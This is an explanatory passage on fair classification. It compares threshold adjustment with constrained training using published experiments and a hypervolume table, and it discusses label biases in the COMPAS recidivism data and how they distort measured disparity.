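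Large experiments suggest that the problem is uncommon with flexible models and plenty of data. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt evaluated thousands of models, and their results favoured threshold adjustment. They argue that previous comparisons were misleading because the methods used different underlying models or aimed for different levels of disparity. To make the methods comparable, they reversed the fairness correction in constrained models by choosing the group thresholds that maximised accuracy.

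Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, each with between about 620,000 and 3.2 million records. Even a tenth of the smallest task's data is more than ten times the size of the COMPAS data. At that scale, sampling error in the thresholds is negligible, and a flexible model can estimate each group's probabilities well. The results are strong evidence for threshold adjustment on large datasets, but they do not show which method is better with 3,000 records.

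### Combining constrained training with thresholds

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) introduces Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), a method that trains a model specifically for later threshold adjustment. GFB first learns a transformation of the features and then applies the same threshold search as FairBayes.

GFB is designed to increase the accuracy that the user regains by relaxing the tolerance. Suppose exact parity requires a cut-off of 0.55 in one group. Moving the cut-off back to 0.50 changes the prediction from 0 to 1 for everyone in that group with a probability in between. Someone with a probability of 0.54 adds 0.08 to the expected number of correct predictions, while someone with a probability of 0.51 adds only 0.02. The user therefore gains most when these people's probabilities are close to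 0.55, so GFB adds a term to the training loss that moves the probabilities towards that value.

Sakata and Fukuchi compared GFB with FairBayes and two forms of constrained training, EPO and FairBiNN. They summarised each method's results by hypervolume (higher is better), which is the area of the accuracy–disparity graph that the method's best results cover.

| Dataset | Records | FairBayes | EPO | FairBiNN | GFB |
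|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (face images) | 202,599 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.692 | 0.820 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 0.785 | 0.724 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| UTKFace (face images) | Over 20,000 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| COMPAS | 5,000–7,000 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.841 | 0.816 |

As in the 2022 experiments, FairBayes beat constrained training on Adult but not on COMPAS. This is consistent with the small-data explanation, but EPO also beat FairBayes on CelebA, by far the largest dataset, so sample size alone cannot explain the ranking.

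The differences on COMPAS are also uncertain. The averages come from five runs, with standard deviations of 0.084 for FairBayes and 0.074 for FairBiNN, so the 0.081 difference between their averages has a standard error of about 0.05. On a second measure, which penalises a method for its poor results, FairBayes did better than both EPO and FairBiNN on all four datasets. GFB did best, with 0.140 on COMPAS compared with 0.172 for FairBayes and 0.216 for FairBiNN (lower is better).

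GFB takes little extra time to train. On COMPAS it took 61 seconds, compared with 49 for FairBayes, and changing the tolerance afterwards took a few thousandths of a second. But its design could be a disadvantage in a small dataset, because it moves more people close to the fairest cut-off, where errors in the scores or thresholds change more predictions. Sakata and Fukuchi did not vary the sample size to check this.

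### Choosing a method for a small dataset

None of these experiments shows that constrained training becomes better below a particular sample size. With a few thousand records, threshold adjustment is the better starting point because the analyst can use cross-fitted scores, change the cut-offs without retraining and see where each error comes from. A model with few parameters is also less likely to overfit than the networks in these comparisons.

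Constrained training is worth testing when the model has to be simple and the fairness measure is equalised odds, especially if the features predict the label differently in each group. It can also help when the law or an organisation's rules forbid using a person's group when making decisions, because a constrained model can use group information in training and then make decisions without it.

An analyst who tries both threshold adjustment and constrained training should compare them at the same measured disparity. If constrained training performs better by less than the standard error of the difference, threshold adjustment is preferable because it is easier to check and maintain.

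### Errors in the COMPAS labels

More data would reduce the sampling errors in these comparisons but not the errors in the labels. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that criminal risk assessment datasets are a poor basis for comparing fairness methods because they contain many measurement biases and errors. The COMPAS data have at least two such problems.

The first comes from how ProPublica built the two-year files. Barenstein found that ProPublica had excluded people without two full years of follow-up if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. As a result, the file of 7,214 people included 998 extra reoffenders, which raised the apparent reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

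If the extra reoffenders resemble the others, the error multiplies everyone's estimated odds of reoffending by about 1.44. A defendant whose correct probability is 0.41 then gets a score of 0.50. This difference of 0.09 is more than three times the typical sampling error of a six-parameter model for the 2,103 white defendants, and it would be just as large with a million records.

The effect on disparity depends on the measure. True positive rates would barely change, because they are calculated only among reoffenders. Positive predictive values would be too high, with an apparent value of 0.60 corresponding to a correct value of about 0.51, so the FairBayes-DPP results are particularly susceptible to this error. An analyst can remove the error by excluding everyone assessed too late for a full two-year follow-up, but this makes the sample smaller.

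The second problem, unequal arrest rates for the same conduct, is harder to fix. Suppose 45% of each group would reoffend, and a classifier flags 60% of reoffenders and 25% of everyone else in both groups. If arrests capture 90% of reoffenders in one group and 75% in the other, the recorded false positive rates are 28% and 31%, because some people who appear not to have reoffended actually did.

The true positive rates would still be correct if arrests were random among the reoffenders in each group. They would be wrong if arrests also depended on features the classifier uses, such as age or prior record. Collecting more records from the same source would make the analyst more confident in the apparent three-point gap in false positive rates, although the true gap is zero.
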